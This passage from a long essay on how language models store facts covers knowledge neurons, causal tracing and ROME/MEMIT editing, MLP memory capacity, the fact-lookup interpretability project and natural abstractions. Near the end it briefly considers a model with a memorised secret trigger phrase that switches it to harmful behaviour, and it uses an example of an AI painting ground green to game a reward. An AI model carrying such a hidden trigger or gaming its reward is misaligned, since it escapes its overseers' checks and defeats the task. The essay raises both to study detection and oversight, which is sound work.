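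Yona and colleagues then replaced the entity's name with "X", gave that position an average entity's vector, and switched on one neuron. On questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63% of the time, compared with less than 2% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The search also found the same neuron for most misspellings of Obama's name, and gave similar results for acronyms and for "Paris" in other languages. The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models, and the researchers tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, which may make the results look better than they are. Still, the results for misspellings and translations show that such neurons don't just track wording. Obama's neuron seems to give access to everything the model recalls about him, rather than store a single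 fact.

Single neurons are probably too small a unit for facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that a model often stores more facts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help store several.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated a whole layer as the memory. To choose the layer, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of what the sentence is about. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The vector's *indirect effect* is the amount of probability that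 this brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The middle MLP layers therefore seemed a good place to try rewriting a fact.

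The method for doing so is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes $W$, the second of the layer's two weight matrices, which holds the neurons' value vectors. Here the key $k$ is no longer one neuron's key vector. It is the list of all the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, averaged over many short random texts that end with the subject's name. The value $v$ is an output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME finds $v$ by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is then

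$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The term $v - Wk$ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The matrix $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$ is a sum over the keys already in the memory, so it records which directions they use most. Multiplying $k$ by the inverse, $C^{-1}$, shifts the change away from those directions. The denominator is a single number that makes $W'k$ exactly equal to $v$. The keys stored in a trained model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

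The formula can be applied to the three capitals. Suppose someone wants the memory to give Lyon as the capital of France, and Lyon's value is at right angles to the other three. The keys give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 \\ -0.24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^T C^{-1} k = 0.82$$

The correction $v - Wk$ is Lyon minus Paris minus 0.6 of Madrid. France's key receives all of it. Any other key receives a share equal to its overlap with (0.82, −0.24) divided by 0.82, which for Spain is 0.37. The scores become:

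| Key | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 0.29 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| Spain | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

France now returns Lyon, as intended. But Spain now returns Rome, by 0.80 to 0.78, although the edit was not meant to change Spain. Italy still returns Rome, but by a margin of only 0.02.

The formula did limit the damage. If the edit had ignored $C$ and used France's own key, Madrid's score for Spain would have dropped to 0.64. But the formula minimises the total squared error over the old facts, and doing so can still leave the right answer to one of them scoring below a wrong one. It also assumes that $W$ started as the best least-squares fit to those facts, which a simple Hebbian sum is not. Even when $W$ does start as the best fit, Spain returns Rome after the edit, by 0.49 to 0.39.

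The underlying problem is that three keys can't be linearly independent in two dimensions. Squaring the overlaps is equivalent to giving each key $(x, y)$ three coordinates, $(x^2, \sqrt{2}\,xy, y^2)$. With the third coordinate, the same formula changes France's capital and leaves Italy's and Spain's exactly as they were.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and ROME worked well on them. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, making one edit at a time. After the edit, the model almost always preferred the false answer to the true one, and it still did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. In the same test, editing knowledge neurons made the model prefer the false answer in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% with no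 edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but the field it gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist, did not change.

This is good evidence that a middle MLP layer can hold a new association and make it available to the rest of the model, but weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored. The researchers choose $v$ to produce the answer they want, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

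An edit can also fail when the prompt is reworded. When Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This would be expected from ROME if the two phrases produce different keys.

### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $V_1$ are the new values, the change to the matrix is

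$$\Delta = (V_1 - W K_1)\, K_1^T \,(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C$ is an average over the keys from a sample of text, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. ROME reproduces its new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a small error on each new fact if that protects the others. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It updates them in order, and at each layer it divides the remaining change equally among the layers not yet updated.

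After 10,000 false facts were written into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases and in 88.6% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, the true answer had the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored near 50% on all three measures, which is about chance, and its performance had begun to decline by 32 edits.

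Edits damage other facts more when they are made one after another, as they would be to keep a model up to date. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT this way. With both methods, performance on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated, though ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT. The example of France's edited capital suggests that performance declines because each edit also affects every key that overlaps with the edited one, and these effects add up.

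Both methods also depend on the assumption that training left $W$ as the least-squares fit to the old facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes MEMIT in these terms. But training minimises next-token prediction error, which is not guaranteed to produce the same matrix.

### How many facts an MLP can hold

Another way to study the question is to build a memory and see how good an MLP could be. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, describe an MLP as a *kernel memory*. This is a Hebbian memory in which a function $K$, the kernel, measures how similar two keys are. In the example of the capitals, $K$ was first the plain overlap and then its square. For a fact $i$ and a wrong answer $j$, the margin has two parts:

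$$\underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i \; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t \; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

The signal comes from the fact itself, and the cross-talk comes from all the other stored facts $t$. When we compare Madrid with Rome for Spain's key, the signal is 1. The cross-talk is −0.8 with plain overlaps and −0.64 with squared ones, so the margins are 0.2 and 0.36.

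To get squared overlaps from an MLP, Garcia and colleagues use a layer of the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

The matrices $A$ and $G$ contain random numbers. Each turns the key $x$ into $m$ numbers, one per neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $B$ is a Hebbian sum that pairs each value with the products for its key. With enough neurons, the resulting similarity is close to the squared overlap. Most current language models have a layer with a similar multiplication, but add a non-linear function.

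If the keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin over $F$ facts is at least

$$1 - c\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of each key and value and $c$ is a constant. To keep this above zero, $md$ has to grow in proportion to $F \log F$. The number of parameters is itself proportional to $md$, so an MLP with $N$ parameters can hold on the order of $N / \log N$ facts.

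No memory can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. With $F$ subjects and $F$ possible answers, recording which answer goes with each subject takes $\log_2 F$ bits per fact. For a million facts, that is about 20 bits each. However, the construction's parameters are exact real numbers. At limited precision, it needs more bits in total, by a further logarithmic factor, so it is optimal in parameter count but not quite in bits.

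A transformer needs more than a margin just above zero, because attention gathers information from the surrounding text and mixes traces of other words into the key. In the original memory of capitals, shifting Spain's key by 0.32, about a third of its length, in the worst direction changes the answer from Madrid to Rome.

Garcia and colleagues tested this by inserting fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer and surrounding each key with irrelevant tokens. An MLP on its own gave every answer correctly as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the transformer became accurate only once the margin was well above zero. In earlier work from the same research group, Dugan and colleagues found that spacing the values further apart let an MLP store more facts but made it harder for a transformer to learn to use them.

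The most efficient version of the new construction calculates its matrices from the keys and values instead of using random numbers. To hold the same number of facts, it needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than a 2024 construction by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained by gradient descent. It needs more parameters when keys or values cluster together, as they do in real language models.

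Researchers have also measured how much information trained models store. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies to estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 20-bit fact would take up about ten parameters. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter using random strings, which contain no patterns for a model to exploit. Dugan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the capacity of language models grows at the best possible rate.

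### Replacing the whole memory

If an MLP is a self-contained store, it should be possible to edit facts by replacing it with another MLP. Garcia and colleagues call this *MLP swapping*. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text about books and their authors, with the facts stored in a separate, frozen MLP. They then trained a new MLP on a revised list in which 10% of the facts were different, and swapped it in without adjusting anything else. The swap scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines whether edits succeed, whether they still work when the prompt is rephrased, and whether other facts stay the same. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%.

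Swapping avoids the damage to Spain because it rebuilds the entire memory using every fact. This would make it hard to use on an existing language model, because building the replacement requires a full list of what the old MLP stored, along with the keys, and no such list exists for a model trained on much of the internet. Swapping may also depend on restrictions that ordinary language models don't have. In their version, Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections and froze parts of the attention layer so that the model could not bypass the MLP or store facts somewhere else.

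The theory shows that an MLP can be an efficient memory of this kind, but not that trained models use the same code. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP is exactly equivalent to a kernel memory over a set of examples. But the values in that memory are the MLP's own outputs, so the proof applies equally to an MLP that has learned a general rule and memorised no facts.

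*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes a similar point about any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds the product of an error vector and an input vector, so the finished matrix is its starting weights plus a sum of these products, with the inputs as keys and the errors as values. This helps explain why trained layers look like memories, but it makes the resemblance less informative, because layers that do something else do too.

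A trained network could instead store facts in the arrangement of its embeddings, with related entities in related positions. Networks trained by gradient descent store the same facts with a sixth to a tenth of the parameters that the best construction needs, so their method, whatever it is, must use something that the construction leaves out.

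## The view that fact lookup has no inner structure worth finding

Nanda and colleagues tried to find out how trained MLP layers look up facts by explaining each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers of their athlete circuit in Pythia 2.8B. They gave up after six or seven person-months. They now recommend treating the lookup as a black box and studying the facts that a model has looked up and how later layers use them.

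They compare the box to a model's table of token embeddings. Researchers study the vectors in that table, but they don't study how each token is matched to its vector, because the matching involves no computation.

### Why adding token scores fails

The five layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The simplest method would be to give each token a basketball score and answer "basketball" whenever the two scores add up to more than some threshold $\theta$. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Imagine a Michael Duncan and a Tim Jordan who did not. If $f$ is the score of a first name and $s$ the score of a surname, the model needs

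$$f_{\text{Michael}} + s_{\text{Jordan}} > \theta, \qquad f_{\text{Tim}} + s_{\text{Duncan}} > \theta$$

$$f_{\text{Michael}} + s_{\text{Duncan}} < \theta, \qquad f_{\text{Tim}} + s_{\text{Jordan}} < \theta$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line shows that the four scores total more than $2\theta$. Adding the two in the bottom line shows that the same scores total less than $2\theta$, so no choice of scores can satisfy all four inequalities.

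A single neuron that reads the summed tokens has the same limitation, because it fires only when a weighted total is high enough. If it fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The same constraint helps explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku uses memorised entries from the addition table. A unit that fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step before it can represent "the sum is 5".

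A neuron can detect one name. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then $\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$ is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. One such neuron per person would be easy to interpret, but it would use up neurons quickly. Nanda and colleagues tested two schemes that need fewer neurons.

### Recognising a name in one step

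Google DeepMind calls the simpler scheme *single-step detokenisation*. Each neuron responds to many names, and each name activates its own combination of neurons. Those neurons write all the facts the model has stored about the person into the residual stream, without using the output of any earlier MLP layer.

If this view were right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team collected nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia can recall, including his sport, his shirt number (23) and his film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation in turn with its average across athletes, and measured how the log probability of each correct answer changed. A neuron's effect on one fact was at most weakly correlated with its effect on another, with one exception. The year the NBA drafted Jordan and the year of an Olympics he played in were moderately correlated,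 perhaps just because both answers are years. Even "basketball" and "NBA" seem to depend on different neurons, though either fact is easy to guess from the other.

The scheme also implies that the five layers work in parallel. But when the team replaced the signal passing from one layer to another with its average, the model did worse, especially for signals from layer 2. This is weaker evidence against the scheme than the nine facts. If layer 2 always made some fixed change, such as doubling the surname's vector, later layers would adapt to it during training and work less well without it, even if they did all the recognition.

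A further test looked for the place where the two halves of the name come together. For any neuron with activation $a$, the *non-linear excess* is

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael, other surname}) - a(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + a(\text{neither})$$

This comes to 0 for a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two tokens, and to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for one that fires only on the full name. Under single-step detokenisation, the neurons whose output goes directly to the sport-reading attention head should create this excess themselves. But the median neuron's own non-linear function produced only about 23% of it. Most of the rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have begun combining the names. Google DeepMind warns that the measurement involved many subjective choices, but the result agrees with the other two tests.

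The test with nine facts covers only one person, and it disables one neuron at a time, which can hide a neuron's role if others compensate. Yona and colleagues also found a counterexample in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, where single early neurons affect many facts about one entity. For 26 of the 48 people on their list, suppressing one neuron clearly and selectively damaged recall. Not every neuron is exclusive to one entity, since the same one ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy. They did not test Pythia, so the two results may differ because the models do.

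### Scrambling the name first

In the other scheme, *hash and lookup*, the early MLP layers would act like a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking code. They would give each name a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, even when two names share a token. Later layers would then look up these codes. Because the codes no longer contain a common "Michael" part, the four inequalities would not be a problem, and a basketball neuron could respond to the codes of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to Michael Duncan's.

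A random-looking code contains no information about sport, so a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the hashing layers and then improve abruptly. The team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the remaining 20%, using ten different splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although it jumped noticeably between layers 4 and 5. Hashing should also treat famous names and arbitrary combinations of first name and surname alike, but known names produced larger MLP outputs as early as layer 1.

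One prediction did hold. If a layer $f$ just adds up contributions from the two tokens, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Most of the layers' outputs scored 60 to 70% on a scale where 0% means that the equation holds exactly and 100% means that its two sides are unrelated. Layers with random weights scored lower. Still, any non-linear layer will break the equation to some extent, whatever its purpose.

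The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup table. It responds more strongly to a baseball player than to an athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already there, but it still separated the players 83% of the time when the researchers removed the relevant directions from its input weights. It also responds to "goal" in "goalkeeping", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

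All this fits a weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers scramble names but also let through or add some information about sport. But this version is very hard to refute. The researchers once thought they had good evidence for it, because the baseball neuron still did slightly better than chance on the part of each athlete's vector at right angles to every other athlete's. They later realised that if the vectors are noisy, that part can still contain some of the signal that baseball players share.

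### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

After these results, Google DeepMind argued that there may have been nothing to find. The argument uses two terms modelled on statistical physics, where the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a gas describe it exactly and its temperature describes it in general terms. A *microfeature* describes an input very specifically, such as "is Michael Jordan". A *macrofeature* is one that many inputs share, such as "the first name is George". The argument then goes roughly as follows:

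1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to determine the answer. If one did, a network could use it to generalise.
2. The intermediate steps of the lookup therefore represent either irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary combinations of microfeatures.
3. To explain a network as a circuit, researchers need intermediate steps with a meaning of their own.
4. So there is no circuit explanation of pure lookup, apart from writing out the whole table.

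The last step allows for one explanation because any neuron is a table. It might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through every name. A layer adds such tables together, and training adjusts them until the total favours the right sport for each athlete. This description is exact but adds nothing to what we already knew. It applies equally to networks that generalise, once we fix a finite list of inputs. A neuron in an image classifier also has a table of activations, but a few words such as "there is a vertical edge on the left" may summarise it, whereas the table for a list of arbitrary facts has no such summary.

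Nanda and colleagues found some support for this view in small networks they trained to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. The researchers knew all the data and could generate as much as they wanted, yet these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. Pythia's size and the many other things it learned from its training text therefore don't fully explain the difficulty.

### How much the argument rules out

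Premise 1 is true by definition, so the question is how many real facts it covers. Recalling an athlete's sport is close to pure memorisation, but a probe given only the surname's embedding can predict the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the name's cultural origin may give another hint. Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb". Where a rule of thumb helps, the network may represent the property that the rule uses, so researchers can reasonably look for it. The network still has to memorise the exceptions.

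Facts can also help predict each other. Google DeepMind gives the example of a set of points with arbitrary colours and shapes, where nearly all the blue points are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses. Memorising both properties together should take less space than memorising them separately. Facts about people are often related in this way; for example, anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A model could retrieve one fact in layer 3 and use it as a macrofeature to help retrieve another in layer 5. The argument as stated doesn't cover this, because it considers only features available before the lookup. But Pythia's nine facts about Jordan showed no sign of shared machinery, even where one fact implies another.

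The weakest part of the argument is the step from "no meaning" to "no explanation". The intermediate states could be meaningless as descriptions of athletes and still have a role in the lookup that people can describe. Similarly, a visitor to a library may learn nothing about a book from its shelf number, but the system for assigning the numbers is easy to explain. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility. For instance, each neuron might be a weak classifier that is right slightly more often than chance, with errors unrelated to those of the other neurons, so that adding their outputs gives a reliable answer. Google DeepMind's objection is that there are endless hypotheses like this, rejecting one doesn't rule out many similar ones, and even a correct one might not be very useful.

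### Small networks that memorise names

A network small enough to design by hand shows what an explanation of this kind could look like. Suppose it must recognise the names of eight famous athletes and reject every other combination of their first names and surnames. Each athlete gets an arbitrary three-digit binary code, which is assigned to both their first name and their surname. Each digit has two neurons, one for 0 and one for 1. A neuron fires only if the codes for the first name and surname both have its value at that digit. The network counts the neurons that fire, subtracts 2.5, and accepts the name if the result is positive.

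| Input | Code of first name | Code of surname | Neurons that fire | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101 | 101 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 101 | 111 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 111 | 000 | 0 | −2.5 |

Six neurons are enough for eight athletes and twelve for 64, because doubling the number of athletes adds only one digit to the code, and so two neurons. Each neuron responds to half of the athletes, who share only a digit that the designer gave them. As premise 2 says, the intermediate states contain no relevant macrofeature. Yet anyone can understand how the network works, predict its mistakes, and add an athlete to it.

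When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, a couple of its neurons used this additive method. Others formed pairs that used a method the researchers hadn't thought of, in which each first name gets a number and the matching surname gets its negative. If Babe is +1, Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, then Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning both total 0, while Peyton Ruth totals 1. One neuron of the pair fires for positive totals and the other for negative totals, and either one firing counts against the name. If the numbers are exact, one pair can handle any number of athletes.

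The subtractive method works only if no first name or surname belongs to more than one famous person, and real names often overlap. To recognise both Michael Jordan and Michael Jackson, it would have to give Jordan and Jackson the same number, and adding Janet Jackson would then make it accept Janet Jordan as well. Its output also shows only that a name is famous, not whose name it is, so later layers of a language model could not use it to find the person's sport. The example is still a useful warning, because the researchers' first guess about the mechanism was only partly right even in a network with six neurons.

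Larger trained networks can also develop codes that people can describe. One network with 50 neurons has to set negative values to zero for 100 separate inputs, few of which are active at once. It gives each input its own group of five to seven neurons. A description made up of the list of groups and three numbers has an error within 13% of the original network's. Which neurons are in which group hardly seems to matter, since groups that the researchers designed worked about as well. But the code appeared only when training penalized large errors more heavily than usual. Under ordinary squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest.

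Spreading the work across every neuron need not prevent an explanation either. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed an MLP layer that uses superposition to check which pairs of inputs are present together, as a network must do to recognise "Michael" and "Jordan". *Compressed Computation* (2025) then trained a network on this task and found a different solution, which it could still explain in detail even though every neuron contributes to every output. But this network follows a general rule, because it has to report on every pair in the same way. A network that memorises must also treat some pairs differently just because they are among the facts it has to memorise.

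These examples suggest treating the coding scheme and the list of codes as separate problems. The scheme can have a short explanation even when the list does not. Knowing the scheme could also be more useful than Google DeepMind supposes, because it would show which other facts are likely to be disturbed by editing one fact.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet found such a scheme for facts in a full language model, but there are candidates. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which an encoder turns each key into a compressed version of its answer, and a linear decoder expands this into the full answer. The number of parameters it needs grows with the number of facts at the same rate as in trained MLPs. The compressed answers can come from a random projection, so they need not mean anything by themselves.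 Dugan and colleagues also found that a single number, calculated from how the answers' vectors are arranged, predicts how large an MLP has to be to store the facts. It accounts for more than 97% of the variation, both for their own MLPs and for trained ones. This is a real regularity in how lookup works, but the matching growth rate doesn't show that trained MLPs use an encoder and decoder.

Other researchers have asked whether networks memorise each item independently, as a table stores its entries. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same images with the same random labels. The networks all learned the labels almost perfectly, but they disagreed about new images, and became more confident as they did so. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed. This supports the idea that there are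 many arbitrary ways to memorise a list, so even a complete explanation of one such network might reveal little about another.

But they also found that a network needs to see each image fewer times when the whole set is larger. If $n$ is the number of images, the number of times it has to see each one to reach 95% accuracy is close to

$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

For random labels, $a$ is 34.7 and $b$ is about 75,000. By this formula, each image takes about 59 presentations in a set of 3,125 and about 36 in a set of 50,000. Attri and Guth take this as evidence that the network does not memorise the pairs independently. But multiplying by $n$ gives a total of $an + b$ presentations, so $b$ could just be a fixed number of presentations needed to get training started. That would fit with $b$ being almost the same for true labels, random labels and images made of random pixels. Attri and Guth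 studied image classifiers and leave open whether facts in language models behave the same way.

In language models, the neurons that are easiest to interpret tend not to be the ones that hold knowledge. *Darkness Visible* sorted the neurons in GPT-2's final MLP layer and identified the roles of 27, all of which help route information. It classed about 3,040 others as entangled and suggested that they encode knowledge spread over many neurons. These might be easier to interpret with sparse autoencoders, it suggested, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary.

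Nanda and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders would be enough. A wide enough one might learn an "is Michael Jordan" feature, but it would describe only the states before and after a layer. If a feature involves many neurons, understanding how the weights compute it would still require understanding each of those neurons. *Transcoders* go further by learning a more readable substitute for the MLP layer itself. When researchers used them to trace "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" through an 18-layer model, the later steps were fairly clear, with one route from the name to basketball and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. At the word "Jordan", they found a feature in layer 1 that had already identified the full name. This revealed some structure in the lookup but did not explain it, and the feature appeared among features for other celebrities and features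 that also responded to unrelated things, such as the word "synergy".

### Leaving the box closed

The recommendation to study only the lookup's output assumes that researchers know where to find it. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) questions the usual assumption that the vector at a name's last token represents the whole entity. Given only that vector, the best models could reproduce the full name for at most 65% of the entities tested, and they reproduced common names more often than rare ones. This suggests that the idea of a multi-token embedding works best for famous people, like the athletes in the original study. It doesn't refute the idea, since a vector can encode someone's sport without encoding their full name.

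In a comment on the work of Nanda and colleagues, Lawrence Chan agrees that memorisation is a reason for pessimism about explaining whole networks. Chan's example is the canary string, a unique random sequence that developers put in documents so they can later check whether a model was trained on them. Models can often repeat these strings, but it is hard to see what structure there could be to find in how they do it. Chan hopes this won't matter much for safety. Perhaps no dangerous capability depends mainly on opaque memory, and people could recognise the circuits that *use* facts without knowing how the model retrieves them, or even what all the facts are.

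This is plausible for planning or deception, which need many steps of reasoning after the facts are available. It is less reassuring when the memorised item is itself the danger. A model could have memorised a secret phrase that switches it to harmful behaviour, and recognising that phrase would be pure lookup. Someone who reads only the results of lookups would see nothing unusual unless they tested that phrase. Nanda and colleagues note that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that they have found every fact the layers supply. One partial check is to measure how much of the model's performance on ordinary text the known facts can account for, but a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text would barely affect that measurement.

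Nanda later reviewed the project and called its results "fairly negative". Nanda still trusts the analysis of the wider circuit, but thinks the work took much longer than it should have and has had few successors. The main lesson Nanda draws is to move away from reverse engineering whole networks and towards other methods, such as transcoders. That is a reasonable judgement about where to spend research time after so many months, but it does not prove that the lookup has no structure. The team had the sports of only 1,500 athletes to work out what 50,000 neurons do, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that an explanation exists.

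Google DeepMind also suggests asking why a network produces a fact rather than how. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if a given training example had been given more or less weight. For a network trained only to memorise a list, the answer is trivial, because each fact comes from the entry that states it. The question is more interesting for a language model, which learned its facts as a by-product of predicting text. Tracing a false claim to the training passages it came from might help a developer correct the data, even if nobody knows which neurons store the claim.

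## The view that a world model is the easiest part of an AI to interpret

Ruthenis expects much more from reading a network's representations than Nanda and colleagues do. In the January 2023 essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that people could learn to read everything an advanced AI knows about the world, and that this would be enough to make the AI safe even if they couldn't read its plans and values.

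The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among them, and notes that even a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) can count as containing one implicitly. Ruthenis uses the term more narrowly, for a distinct part of the AI that holds its concepts and can simulate situations with them. Most of the essay's arguments are about the stored concepts, not the simulations.

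Suppose a company trains an AI to restore a forest and rewards it for the amount of green in satellite photos. Painting the ground green would earn as much reward as planting trees. But an AI that is good at predicting what the photos will show probably has a concept of a tree. If engineers could find that concept, they could define the goal in terms of trees rather than pixels.

Ruthenis thinks interpreting a world model would be easier than interpreting anything else that would suffice, but does not think it would be easy. The essay reports no experiments, so its case depends on whether its premises are true.

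### Concepts as features of the world

One premise of this view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth proposed. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use. The third is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

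A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Chaos helps explain why such short summaries exist. When balls bounce in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until nothing can be predicted from the starting arrangement except quantities that never change, such as the total energy and the number of balls. Any mind trying to predict the box has only these quantities to work with. Similarly, the flutter of one leaf has no predictable effect on the next valley, but the number and size of the trees may affect how much water reaches it.

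The first two claims are about the physical world and about people, so only observation can settle them. Wentworth hopes to prove theorems about the third. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves one such theorem, about when a concept in one mind must be translatable into the concepts of another.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different hidden variables, called *latents*. The observations could be leaves from opposite sides of a tree, and Alice's latent $\Lambda$ could be the tree's species. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

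$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once the species is known, one leaf provides no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either leaf alone is enough to identify the species. Real leaves would probably fail mediation, because leaves from the same tree are also both affected by its age and health, so a natural latent would have to include those too.

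If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob may never think about species, but his latent has to account for everything the two leaves have in common, including their species. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the first leaf itself as his latent, since someone who already knows that leaf can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first leaf alone. Bob could also use the second leaf, so Alice's latent must be a function of that leaf alone too, which is the redundancy condition.

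The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, but natural latents don't always exist. Alice and Bob must also already agree in their predictions and divide the world into the same observations, and the division can matter. If two particles are always on the same side of a room, the position of either one shows which side. But if Bob describes the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint shows the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

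A bigger limitation for interpretability is that the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. An encrypted file determines its contents, but someone without the key can't read them. Similarly, the AI's internal state could determine the number of living trees and still be unreadable in practice.

Wentworth and Lorell cite observations as evidence for convergence. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already narrowed down the possible meanings. Researchers can also merge parts of separately trained neural networks, which suggests the networks represent things in similar ways. This is decent evidence about people and today's networks, but many of those networks learned from human text and photographs, so they are not a strong test of what a very different mind would learn.

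### One format for many users

Even if an AI has the concept of a tree, engineers still have to find it. Ruthenis's reason for optimism comes from an earlier post, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, which imagines a customer ordering a sculpture from an artist. If there are only ten possible sculptures, they can agree on a numbered list, and the customer can order "7". This works only if 7 always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to list, the customer has to describe the sculpture by features such as the number of figures, their heights and their expressions. Someone who learned this format could read every order.

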